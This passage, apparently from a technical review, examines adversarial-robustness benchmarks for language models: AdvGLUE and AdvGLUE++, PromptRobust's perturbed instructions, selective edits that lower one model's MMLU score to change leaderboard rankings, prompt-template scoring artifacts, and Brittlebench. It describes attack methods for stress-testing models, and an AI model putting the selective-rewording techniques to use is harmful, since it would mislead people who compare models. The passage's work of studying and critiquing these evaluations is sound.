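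The main doubt about AdvGLUE++ is whether its labels are correct. *DecodingTrust* describes no vote by annotators, whereas AdvGLUE's workers had rejected more than half of the word-level texts they saw. QQP labels are especially sensitive, because changing one word in one of two equivalent questions can easily give them different meanings. GPT-4's accuracy did not fall on the QQP items that people had checked. On the new items made against Alpaca, it scored 23.1% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The changes may have fooled both models in the same way, or the models may have correctly classified the questions as no longer equivalent. Human labels would be needed to determine which.

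How the results are calculated adds to the uncertainty. Wang, Chen and colleagues define the attack success rate on AdvGLUE++ as one minus accuracy, so it includes items the model would have got wrong without the perturbation. They measure every reported accuracy drop from the same baselines, 87.6% for GPT-4 and 79.1% for GPT-3.5, although the three new sets may not be based on the same original items.

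Some of the most striking success rates may also rest on very few texts. The paper highlights a 100% rate for BERT-Attack against GPT-3.5, using texts made against Vicuna for one half of MNLI. On the same task, TextBugger's rates against the two GPT models are 38.46% and 76.92%, which match 5 and 10 successes out of 13. TextFooler's rates are 76.47% and 88.24%, which match 13 and 15 successes out of 17.

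*LBA* (2026), a later attack paper, interprets the same kind of test differently. It gave GPT-4o film reviews that several attacks had altered to fool BERT, to check whether the meaning had survived. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original reviews correctly. The rate for the altered reviews was between 60.6% and 66.2%, apparently the share to which GPT-4o still gave the original label. *LBA* treats a higher rate as a sign of better preserved meaning, while *DecodingTrust* would count the remaining answers as successful transfers. A second model's wrong answer can mean that the attack fooled it or that the alteration changed the text's meaning, and transfer results can't distinguish the two without human labels.

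### What the score means for a newer model

Each frozen item is one of many texts an attack could have generated from the same original. If the labels are right, accuracy on the frozen items is therefore an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy for those originals, and can be far above it. GPT-4's 78.2% on AdvGLUE reflects how often texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa also fooled GPT-4, but doesn't measure how GPT-4 would do against an attack aimed at it.

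A chat model's score on a frozen test set also depends on the wording around the items. A more detailed task description cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered QQP items from 85.4% to 61.1%, while the perturbations lowered it by only 3.4 points under the basic prompt. Some errors are failures to follow the answer format. Under a longer system prompt that warned of altered inputs, GPT-3.5 gave an answer outside the permitted options on 9.8% of the AdvGLUE items, compared with 2.6% of the unaltered ones. Two scores on the same frozen items are hard to compare unless both evaluations use the same prompt and treat invalid answers the same way.

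Frozen test sets also become less secure over time. AdvGLUE's test labels were originally secret, and researchers had to upload their models to a server to get a score, which was impractical for outsiders testing a model available only through a company's interface. According to AdvGLUE's website, the team released the test set with detailed annotations on 25 January 2024. Any model trained on web text since then may have seen the answers. Before the release, the leaderboard had received no entries since July 2022, and ten of its twelve entries came from the benchmark's own university.

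The two sets remain in use. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) counts both among the four main benchmarks with adversarial misspellings. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, included them in a suite of over 40 tests that they ran on more than 50 models. They report that OpenAI's GPT-4o was susceptible to adversarial attacks and that ChatGPT was weak on MNLI-based prompts. Their overview misleadingly calls the AdvGLUE items "jailbreak prompts". The items are ordinary classification questions with altered wording and are not designed to get around a model's safety rules.

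Deniz and colleagues used only 576 AdvGLUE items, apparently most of the public development set, and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++. A score near 78% on 576 items has a 95% margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, and the margin for a single task is much wider. A paper that reports an "AdvGLUE score" should therefore state which part of the set it used.

The accuracy drop in *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, avoids the shared baseline of the earlier results. For N items it is

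Δ = (1/N) Σ (c_i − a_i),

where c_i is 1 if the model answers the original version of item i correctly and 0 otherwise, and a_i is the same for the altered version. Because each altered text is paired with its own original, an item that the model gets wrong in both versions adds nothing to the drop. The formula does not correct wrong labels, however, and the study used AdvGLUE++ for its altered texts.

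More recent scores are scarce and cover small models. Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, has entries from February 2026 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose best fine-tuned version scored 76.73, and Llama 3.1 8B, whose best version scored 50.3. The Qwen score is close to GPT-4's from 2023, but the two results may differ in prompt and scoring, and Qwen2.5 came out after AdvGLUE's labels became public. These scores also don't show how robust the strongest models of 2026 are. To measure that, researchers would have to attack recent models, have people label the new texts, and keep those labels private.

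## Attacking prompts and benchmark questions for large language models, 2023 onward

Most of the attacks described so far choose their next edit by following changes in a classifier's scores. A prompted language model returns text. If the provider doesn't also supply probabilities, an edit that lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 55% looks the same as an edit with no effect, so the search has no scores to follow. The answer may also be anywhere in a long response, and each call takes longer and costs more than a call to a classifier.

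### Scoring a generated answer

A TextAttack goal function has to extract the answer from a model's response before scoring it. It can search for an option letter or a label word, or use an LLM judge to check whether the response matches the correct answer. The designer has to decide how to count a response with no recognisable answer. If it counts as wrong, an attack can succeed just by disrupting the format of the response.

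Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, attacked open models on multiple-choice questions, which makes scoring easier. They let the model write a single token, read it as an option letter, and counted anything else as wrong. To guide the search, they took the model's raw scores z for the four option letters and converted them to probabilities:

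p_A = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) + e^(z_C) + e^(z_D)),

and likewise for B, C and D. These probabilities only compare the letters with each other. Suppose the model gives 6% to "A", 2% to "B", 1% each to "C" and "D", and 90% to starting its reply with "The". The formula puts A at 60%, but the model would most likely write "The" and get no credit.

An attacker without access to these scores can ask the same question several times, with the model set to vary its answers, and use the share of correct answers as the score. Collecting ten answers per candidate requires ten times as many queries as collecting one, and still measures the share only in steps of ten percentage points.

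Accuracy can also guide the search when the attack alters an instruction that many items share. Even if each answer is only right or wrong, accuracy over 200 items can fall gradually as the instruction gets worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *PromptRobust*, but it requires a run through the dataset for every candidate instruction. They needed about 100 runs on average to produce one altered instruction, or 20,000 calls with 200 items. They considered this too expensive for GPT-4 and instead tested that model on instructions altered to fool ChatGPT.

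### Which part of the prompt to edit

An altered instruction affects every item, so one bad edit can invalidate a whole run, but a person needs to check only one text. Altered questions must each be checked, though a bad edit affects only one item. Answer options are the riskiest part to edit, because a small change can make a wrong option correct, and a changed option label can cause errors in the program that extracts the answer. Zhu and colleagues edited only the instruction, while Dubrovsky and colleagues also allowed edits to the question but not to the options.

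Some words within the instruction also need protection, especially the labels the model is supposed to answer with. PromptBench's *Prompt Attack*, a tutorial for a library of evaluation tools, protects the two labels in a sentiment task and the word "content", a placeholder for the review. If the instruction puts the labels in single quotation marks, a quirk in TextAttack means the user has to include the closing mark when listing them, as `positive'` and `negative'`. Another version of the tutorial, PromptBench's *prompt attack*, lists the labels without the mark, although its instruction puts them in quotation marks. If the quirk applies there too, the labels are unprotected, and the attack may replace the words that the scoring program looks for. Printing a few altered instructions before a long run would reveal the problem.

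The evaluation platform OpenCompass reuses these attacks. Its set-up guide, *Prompt Attack*, has users install TextAttack 0.3.8, a version released before TextAttack added a goal function for models that return only a label. According to the Chinese version of the guide, *提示词攻击*, the attack changes only the field that holds the instruction. In the guide's example, an entailment task, the two sentences the model must compare stay unchanged.

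### PromptRobust's attacks on instructions

Zhu and colleagues first released their benchmark as PromptBench, which is now the name of the wider library. Their seven attacks work at four levels. The table shows how each attack changed the instruction "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", and the average relative drop in performance across all models and datasets.

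| Attack | Level | Change to the example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Character | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | Character | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% |
| TextFooler | Word | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" | 31% |
| BERT-Attack | Word | "sum" for "answer" | 33% |
| CheckList | Sentence | Adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
| StressTest | Sentence | Adds "and false is not true" | 11% |
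| Translation | Meaning | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

For the translation attack, GPT-4 wrote instructions in six languages, ten per language for each dataset, and Google's translator turned them back into English. The character- and word-level attacks are adapted from TextAttack, with some stricter thresholds. TextFooler's minimum word similarity rose from 0.5 to 0.6, and BERT-Attack's minimum sentence similarity rose from 0.2 to 0.8. TextFooler exempts texts of fewer than 15 words from its sentence check, and Zhu and colleagues don't mention whether they kept this exemption. The mathematics instruction has 13 words, so the exemption would explain how "calculate the address" got through.

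They measure the damage by the performance drop rate. Let P be the original instruction, P′ the altered one, x an item, y its correct answer and f the model. M scores the model's output, as 1 or 0 for classification and by overlap with a reference answer for reading comprehension and translation. Then

PDR = 1 − Σ M(f(P′, x), y) / Σ M(f(P, x), y),

where both sums run over the whole dataset. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 63% gives a PDR of 0.30, and so does a fall from 20% to 14%. A negative value means that the altered instruction worked better. Because the attack searches for a harmful instruction on the same items that the PDR then uses, the drop on new items could be smaller.

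The study covers 13 datasets and 4,788 altered prompts. (The formula printed for this total gives 3,444 because it multiplies one term by three twice, but 4,788 is correct.) Zhu and colleagues started with nine models and excluded three that could hardly do the tasks with ordinary instructions. For the other six, performance fell on average by 8% for GPT-4 and Flan-UL2, 13% for Flan-T5-large, 18% for ChatGPT, 51% for Llama 2 and 69% for Vicuna.

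The two largest drops are hard to interpret. With its original instructions, Vicuna averaged 21% on SST-2, where guessing between two labels gives 50%. Many of its responses evidently contained no valid label even before the attack. Llama 2 averaged 15% on QNLI, another task with two labels. Because the drops are relative to the original scores, small losses from such low scores become large percentages. The other four models lost about 12% on average, which is much milder than the paper's general conclusion that language models are not robust to altered prompts.

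The 8% figure for GPT-4 is probably too low, because the altered instructions had been optimised against ChatGPT and such instructions transferred poorly between models. For example, instructions that TextFooler had altered to attack ChatGPT lowered performance by only 4% on Flan-T5-large and 3% on Flan-UL2.

Another test combined altered instructions with the altered items of AdvGLUE. GPT-4 answered 66.9% of these items correctly with ordinary instructions but only 10.7% with instructions altered by TextFooler. Its accuracy fell to 2.0% on SST-2, 1.3% on QQP and 0% on RTE. These tasks have two labels, so guessing would get about half the items right. Scores near zero suggest that the responses contained no valid label, or that the altered instruction specified the wrong one. In either case, the scores don't measure how well GPT-4 understood the items.

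Three solved examples in the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%, perhaps partly because they show the model what an answer should look like.

To check the edits, five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and accepted at least 85% on average. They rejected "pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful" but accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", so their standard was fairly generous. Removing unacceptable instructions lowered the average drop TextFooler caused only from 31% to 29%. The volunteers rated only 100 instructions, so it is unclear how the researchers chose which others to remove. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

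### Lowering one model's score on MMLU

Benchmarks are usually used to compare models, so an edit that harms one model more than its competitors can do more damage than one that harms them all. Dubrovsky and colleagues looked for such edits in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. They used its 285 development questions and three open models (Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). In each run, one model was the target and the other two were references. Ideally, all three would answer the original question correctly and only the target would fail the edited version.

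After screening 17 TextAttack recipes, the researchers chose BAE, which replaces words with BERT's predictions, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. They first ran both recipes in their usual form, then added a selective rule that accepts an edited question only if the target model answers it wrongly and both reference models answer it correctly. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

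| Target (initial accuracy) | Rule | BAE: target | BAE: reference models | DeepWordBug: target | DeepWordBug: reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (59%) | Usual | −12 | Qwen −6, Llama −5 | −12 | Qwen −2, Llama −4 |
| Qwen2-7B (74%) | Usual | −22 | Mistral −8, Llama −9 | −15 | Mistral −4, Llama −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (69%) | Usual | −16 | Mistral −6, Qwen −5 | −8 | Mistral −1, Qwen 0 |
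| Mistral-7B (59%) | Selective | −13 | Qwen 0, Llama +2 | −12 | Qwen +1, Llama 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (69%) | Selective | – | – | −6 | Mistral 0, Qwen +1 |

With the usual recipes, the target model lost between 6 and 14 points more than each reference model in every case in the paper's results. This contradicts the paper's description of these recipes as barely selective, with average gaps that rarely exceed five points. A larger loss for the target is expected, because the search uses only the target's answers. The difference was enough to change the ranking when BAE attacked Qwen. Qwen's accuracy fell from 74% to 52%, and Llama took first place with 60%.

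The reference models are almost guaranteed to keep their scores under the selective rule, because it discards every edit that makes one of them fail. A stronger test would use a fourth model that played no part in choosing the edits. The rule does help screen out edits that change the correct answer, since an edit has probably not done so if two other models still choose the original answer. This is useful because human readers rated BAE's edits worst or joint worst in the surveys described earlier, and Dubrovsky and colleagues report no human ratings of their own.

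The rule may also weaken the attack. As the paper describes it, the rule applies to every version of the question, so it would reject any intermediate version that the target still answers correctly. The attack could then never combine edits that fail on their own. Putting the test of the reference models in the goal function would let the search pass through such versions, because the test would apply only to the final text.

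The table omits the other selective results because seven of the cells come from college chemistry alone. Most of these cells give the accuracy on all subjects minus a chemistry score, so the supposed drop includes the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The largest reported effect, Llama's fall of 37 points, is one of these. A separate comparison of model sizes lists Qwen2-7B as losing 5 points to the usual BAE recipe, although it lost 22 as the target in the first experiment. The 5-point figure matches Qwen's result when Llama was the target, so it is probably a copying error.

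Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude from the size comparison that larger models may be more sensitive to some edits. But the largest model in each comparison was always the target, so one would expect it to lose the most points. Llama-3.2-11B and Llama-3.2-3B each lost 17 points to BAE when they were the target, which gives no reason to think the larger model is more sensitive.

A second method needs only the models' answers. A language model writes five paraphrases of each question, and the researchers score each paraphrase by whether the target gets it wrong and whether the reference models keep their answers. Choosing among the paraphrases lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training the paraphraser for three rounds on its best and worst attempts lowered it to 71%. An appendix lists the target as Qwen3-8B instead. The edits can look natural, as when one changed the unfinished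 sentence "Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by" to "How can large triplet repeat expansions be identified?"

When the researchers gave the target's result 95% of the weight, the same method raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 86% and lowered Llama's from 64% to 48%.

### What this means for leaderboards

Whoever publishes a reworded version of a benchmark can favour one model through the choice of wording, and a reader who sees only fluent questions with correct answers is unlikely to notice. A company normally cannot do this on somebody else's leaderboard, because it cannot rewrite the questions. A designer can also introduce the bias by accident, since generating the perturbations by attacking one model puts that model at a disadvantage, as happened to BERT on AdvGLUE.

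Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend independent audits, numbered versions of each benchmark, and randomised question sets that change regularly. A designer can also choose the edits before seeing any model's answers, or attack every model being compared and test them all on the combined set. Even with these precautions, small differences between models deserve little weight. On 285 questions, an accuracy of 74% has a 95% margin of error of about five points, the same as the initial gap between Qwen and Llama.

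### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Some of the measured harm may come from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels or the requested answer format. They first used conventional scoring, which compared the probabilities of the answer options, extracted a marked answer or counted the words shared with a reference answer. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash as an LLM judge to decide whether each response matched the correct answer.

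On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so under at least one template the scoring apparently failed to identify the model's answers correctly. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues give the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible for 12 results with a standard deviation that small. They probably meant 1.7.

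They also measured whether different templates rank the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns. The last column comes from a check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

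| Benchmark | ρ, conventional scoring | ρ, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The judge removes much of the disagreement on the first four benchmarks. It makes no difference on MATH, because the conventional program already recognises equivalent forms of an answer. A careful rule can therefore be as good as a judge. Hua and colleagues found a similar improvement for Llama 2, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so the effect is not limited to newer models.

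They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. That holds for average accuracy, but the last column shows that individual answers still change. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under every template. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and these changes mostly cancel out in the average. An attacker who could pick the worst template for each question would get a wrong answer on all of that 27%.

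The study gives good reason to doubt the most extreme results on altered instructions, such as GPT-4's 0% on RTE. It doesn't directly test adversarial edits, because its templates leave the question unchanged and were not selected by a search for failures. The same doubt applies to the MMLU results. Dubrovsky and colleagues scored a single token, and one of their edits changed "Answer:" to "note", which may have removed the cue to reply with a letter. Rerunning the altered questions with free-form answers and a judge would show how many of the failures are real.

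Later work has raised doubts about the judges. In an experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, using two judge prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark for this sensitivity to prompt wording. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and choosing the better response leaves more room for opinion than checking an answer against a known solution. On that simpler task, Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the students overall, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the answers are short phrases about a story and the students also disagreed most with each other.

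## Fixed perturbations applied without a search, 2020 onward

A fixed perturbation needs only one extra call per item, so it suits models that are too slow or expensive to attack with a search.

### From CheckList to HELM, 2020–2022

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering. In their method, CheckList, the tester draws up a grid of linguistic abilities and test types, and a program helps generate many cases. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises the three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses a set of simple examples to check one behaviour. An invariance test changes an input without changing its label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the label in a known way. For a sentiment classifier, adding a typo to a review would be an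 invariance test, and adding "I want my money back" would be a directional one. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

The next toolkits added more edits. *TextFlint* (2021) combined general and task-specific edits, adversarial attacks and tests on selected subsets of the data, and produced a report on the results. *NL-Augmenter* (2021) collected task-specific transformations from contributors with more than 90 affiliations between them. *AugLy* (2022) based its edits on changes people make to content online, such as inserting punctuation or look-alike characters into text. It offers over 100 edits for text, images, audio and video, and can record how strongly each one changed the input.

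*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) brought such tests into a general evaluation of language models. It measures invariance only in text classification, question answering and information retrieval, because it is hard to specify how an edit should affect the reference answer in long generated texts. It also measures equivariance, or whether a model's answer changes correctly when an edit changes the meaning. No general program can write such edits together with their new answers, so HELM used altered versions that the creators of the original datasets had supplied.

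### How Brittlebench is built

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues at Meta and two universities, is a set of invariance tests. It is built as a wrapper around lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program that gives a model benchmark questions and scores the answers. The wrapper edits the questions, then runs the harness as usual, so in principle it works with any text benchmark the harness supports.

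The main experiments use 15 edits in four groups.

| Group | Edit | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos | Probability 0.5 for each word and 0.5 for each character |
| Word-level | Splitting or merging words | Probability 0.3 for each word |
| Word-level | Inserting runs of spaces | Probability 0.1 after a character; 1 to 10 spaces |
| Word-level | Deleting stop words; adding spaces around punctuation | No adjustable setting listed |
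| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Five characters at each end |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | No adjustable setting listed |
| Paraphrase | New words, new syntax or free rewording | GPT-4o writes the text |

The typo, split and merge perturbations use AugLy's functions. If the two typo probabilities work as the paper describes, the typo setting is very strong. About half the words in a question would contain typos, and "precipitation" would have six or seven wrong letters if it were one of them.

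The six benchmarks are all multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, the mathematics test MathQA, the logic test LogiQA and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Romanou and colleagues tested three Llama models, three Qwen3 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning and asked both commercial models to return only the answer letter. For the open models, they describe comparing the probabilities of the answer options.

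### What the edits cost each model

The table gives each model's average accuracy on the original questions, then the percentage points it lost under the most harmful edit in each group. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
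| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | No loss |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | No loss |

Each figure comes from the worst edit in its group, so the figures for two models in the same column may come from different edits. Claude's word-level loss of 6.49 points comes from runs of spaces, while GPT-5's loss of 9.32 points comes from typos. Claude's loss from typos is only 4.28 points. Averaged over all six word-level edits, the losses are 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The word-level group also has twice as many edits as any other group, which makes it more likely to include a harmful one.

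Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the six benchmarks. The 95% intervals for the word-level losses run from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The intervals overlap too much to tell from the table which model is more robust.

Padding barely affected GPT-5's score, but each of the other 12 edits lowered it by at least 3.5 points. Even adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, while no other model in the table lost more than 1.1 points to that edit. Such consistent losses could come from real sensitivity to the edits or from a difference between runs, such as a changed setting. If a difference between runs caused 3.5 points of each loss, typos themselves would have lowered GPT-5's score by about 5.8 points, not far from Claude's 4.28. Rerunning the original questions alongside the altered ones would show whether the baseline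 was stable.

The paper's conclusion gives a maximum performance loss of about 21%, while its abstract gives 12%. The 21% figure is in percentage points and comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy halved from 43.48% to 21.87% when five quotation marks were added at each end of the prompt. The paper also reports a loss larger than either stated maximum. With solved examples in the prompt, the same edit lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27.34 points, from 76.72% to 49.38%.

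Answer scoring probably accounts for part of these extreme losses. The paper has two sets of results for the open models, with very different baselines. Qwen3-32B averages 54.76% on the unaltered questions in one set and 81.53% in the other, which is the set in the table above. The lower figures probably come from comparing option probabilities. The higher ones probably come from a procedure described in the appendix, in which the model reasons freely, then writes its letter in an answer tag for a program to extract.

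In the second set, padding with quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.67% when the prompt contained solved examples. This is well below chance, so many of its responses probably contained no answer that the program could extract. Without solved examples, the three kinds of padding cut this model's score by an average of 9.5 points in the second set, but only 2.4 in the first. Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern, losing an average of 4.0 points in the second set and 6.4 in the first, so the choice of scoring doesn't explain all of the harm. But Hua and colleagues' objection about prompt templates also applies to the largest losses, since a model may know the answer and fail to give it in the expected form.

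A smaller test on three more models suggests that padding affects other families too. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA, the most harmful padding lowered scores by 17.74 points for Mistral-8B, 16.60 for Gemma 3 4B and 7.97 for Phi-4-mini.

### Rankings, stronger edits and combinations

A single edit reordered the six open models in 63% of cases, but some edits changed the ranking much more than others. Without solved examples, Spearman's rank correlation between the original and altered rankings averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so the line breaks usually changed the ranking by more than one such swap.

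Many of the other changes are less serious than one would expect from the 63%. Even the mildest edits changed the ranking in about half of the tasks, probably because some models were already almost tied. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are less than two points apart in the table above, so a small change can reverse them. A better test for a leaderboard would count only reversals between models whose original gap was larger than its margin of error.

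The amount of editing also affects accuracy. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typos, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B lost accuracy fairly steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks at the ends of the prompt made little difference, while extra quotation marks caused sharper drops.

They also applied edits in pairs to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either edit did alone, and the result depended on which edit came first. A benchmark that combines edits therefore has to specify their order as well as their settings.

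### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

To measure how often individual answers change while the average score stays stable, Romanou and colleagues put each model's results into a table with one row per item and one column per version of the text, including the original. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The following invented example has four items and four versions.

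| Item | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share correct, a | a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Accuracy is 50% in every column, so comparing averages would show no effect. But the model answers items 2 and 3 correctly in only half of their versions.

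The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean. For ones and zeros with a share a of ones, it equals a(1 − a). Eight of the 16 entries are ones, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the items' shares + average variance within items.

The first part measures differences in item difficulty, because the model answers some items correctly in most versions and others in few. The shares are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, so their variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125. The second part measures sensitivity to the prompt and is the average of the last column, (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.25.

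The brittleness score is the within-item variance divided by the total variance, here 0.125 / 0.25 = 50%. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues divide the sum of the within-item variances by the sum of the total variances. They score a benchmark the same way, summing over models.

Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open models and for more than about 25% for the commercial ones. Larger open models did not have consistently lower scores than smaller ones. Prompt sensitivity accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks.

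These shares are upper bounds, because each model answered each version only once. A model may give different answers to identical prompts, and this randomness cannot be separated from the effect of an edit with only one run per version. If a model answers an item correctly 80% of the time however the question is worded, the expected variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With many versions, nearly all of that variance would be counted as prompt sensitivity. Running each version several times would make it possible to estimate variation between runs as a third part of the variance. The problem affects the commercial models most, since scoring a fixed model by its option probabilities should give nearly the same result every time.

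Guessing also produces a high brittleness score. If a model guessed independently on the original and all 15 altered versions of each item, about 15/16, or 94%, of the variance would fall within items. The model would look extremely brittle even though the edits had no effect on it. Romanou and colleagues explain the high scores for MMLU and GPQA by arguing that many models have reached similar competence on them, so robustness now separates the models. GPQA's questions are very hard, so near-guessing by the small models is at least as plausible an explanation for that benchmark. A brittleness score should therefore appear next to the model's accuracy.

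Romanou and colleagues point out that adding more aggressive edits to the catalogue would raise every model's score. Scores from different catalogues are therefore not comparable.

### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, might help it answer perturbed questions correctly. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5, using questions with typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Of 83,870 questions, the model answered 3,413 correctly only with chain of thought and 1,454 correctly only without it.

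| Prompt | Original questions | Altered questions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| Chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points, or 15% of the loss without it. The paper reports 17%, apparently because it divided by the smaller loss. The analysis includes only questions for which a program could extract an answer from both responses. If the edits made some responses unreadable, leaving out those questions would hide part of the harm.

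The edits also seem to have worsened the reasoning itself. GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, rated the reasoning lower on altered questions, by 2.61 points out of 100 according to the paper's text and 2.15 according to its table. Higher-rated reasoning was more often followed by a correct answer, but the judge's prompt included the correct answer, which may have influenced its ratings even though it was instructed to ignore whether the model was right.

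### When an edit breaks the task

Two further benchmarks, HumanEval (writing Python functions) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems), require longer output. Word-level edits cut accuracy on HumanEval from 37.20% to 0.92% for Qwen3-32B and from 47.56% to 1.83% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models copied the errors from the edited prompts into their code. For example, after an edit split words in the prompt, a model wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which preserves the logic but cannot run.

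A HumanEval prompt already contains code that the model has to continue, and typos can damage that code, so this collapse is not good evidence of lost programming ability. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids the problem by restricting typos to the docstring, which describes the task in ordinary language, and leaving the program's names and syntax intact.

On GSM8K, the word-level edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 14.88 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 3.22. Padding lowered Qwen's score from 65.05% to 20.47%, while added context raised Llama's from 53.75% to 65.58%. Some edits therefore reversed the two models' ranking without changing the question or its correct answer.

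### Checking that the correct answer stays the same

Brittlebench requires an edit to preserve the expected answer and the information needed to reach it, but not the meaning of the whole text. Adding a persona meets this criterion because it changes what a message says without changing the correct answer to a science question. Deleting "of" from a quantitative relation may make the question ambiguous, in which case the edit fails even if the rest of the text is unchanged.

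Preserving a question's correct answer is easier than preserving its meaning. When Tran asked a judge whether the meaning had stayed the same, the judge accepted 74% of the word-level edits tested from the perturber catalogue. The other 26% may still have left the correct answer unchanged, so this figure does not contradict Brittlebench's much higher one.

To validate the edits, Romanou and colleagues tested the four they considered most likely to change an answer: typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. Three expert annotators compared 35 altered questions with their originals for each combination of edit and benchmark, 840 pairs in all. They recorded whether the edit had changed or removed something crucial and, if so, whether it was a logical word, a mathematical expression, or a scientific constant or keyword.

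GPT-5 then applied the same procedure to 2,400 pairs, 100 for each combination. It found five failures, a preservation rate of 99.8%. In such cases, the edit had damaged text such as the phrase "greater than" or mathematical notation.

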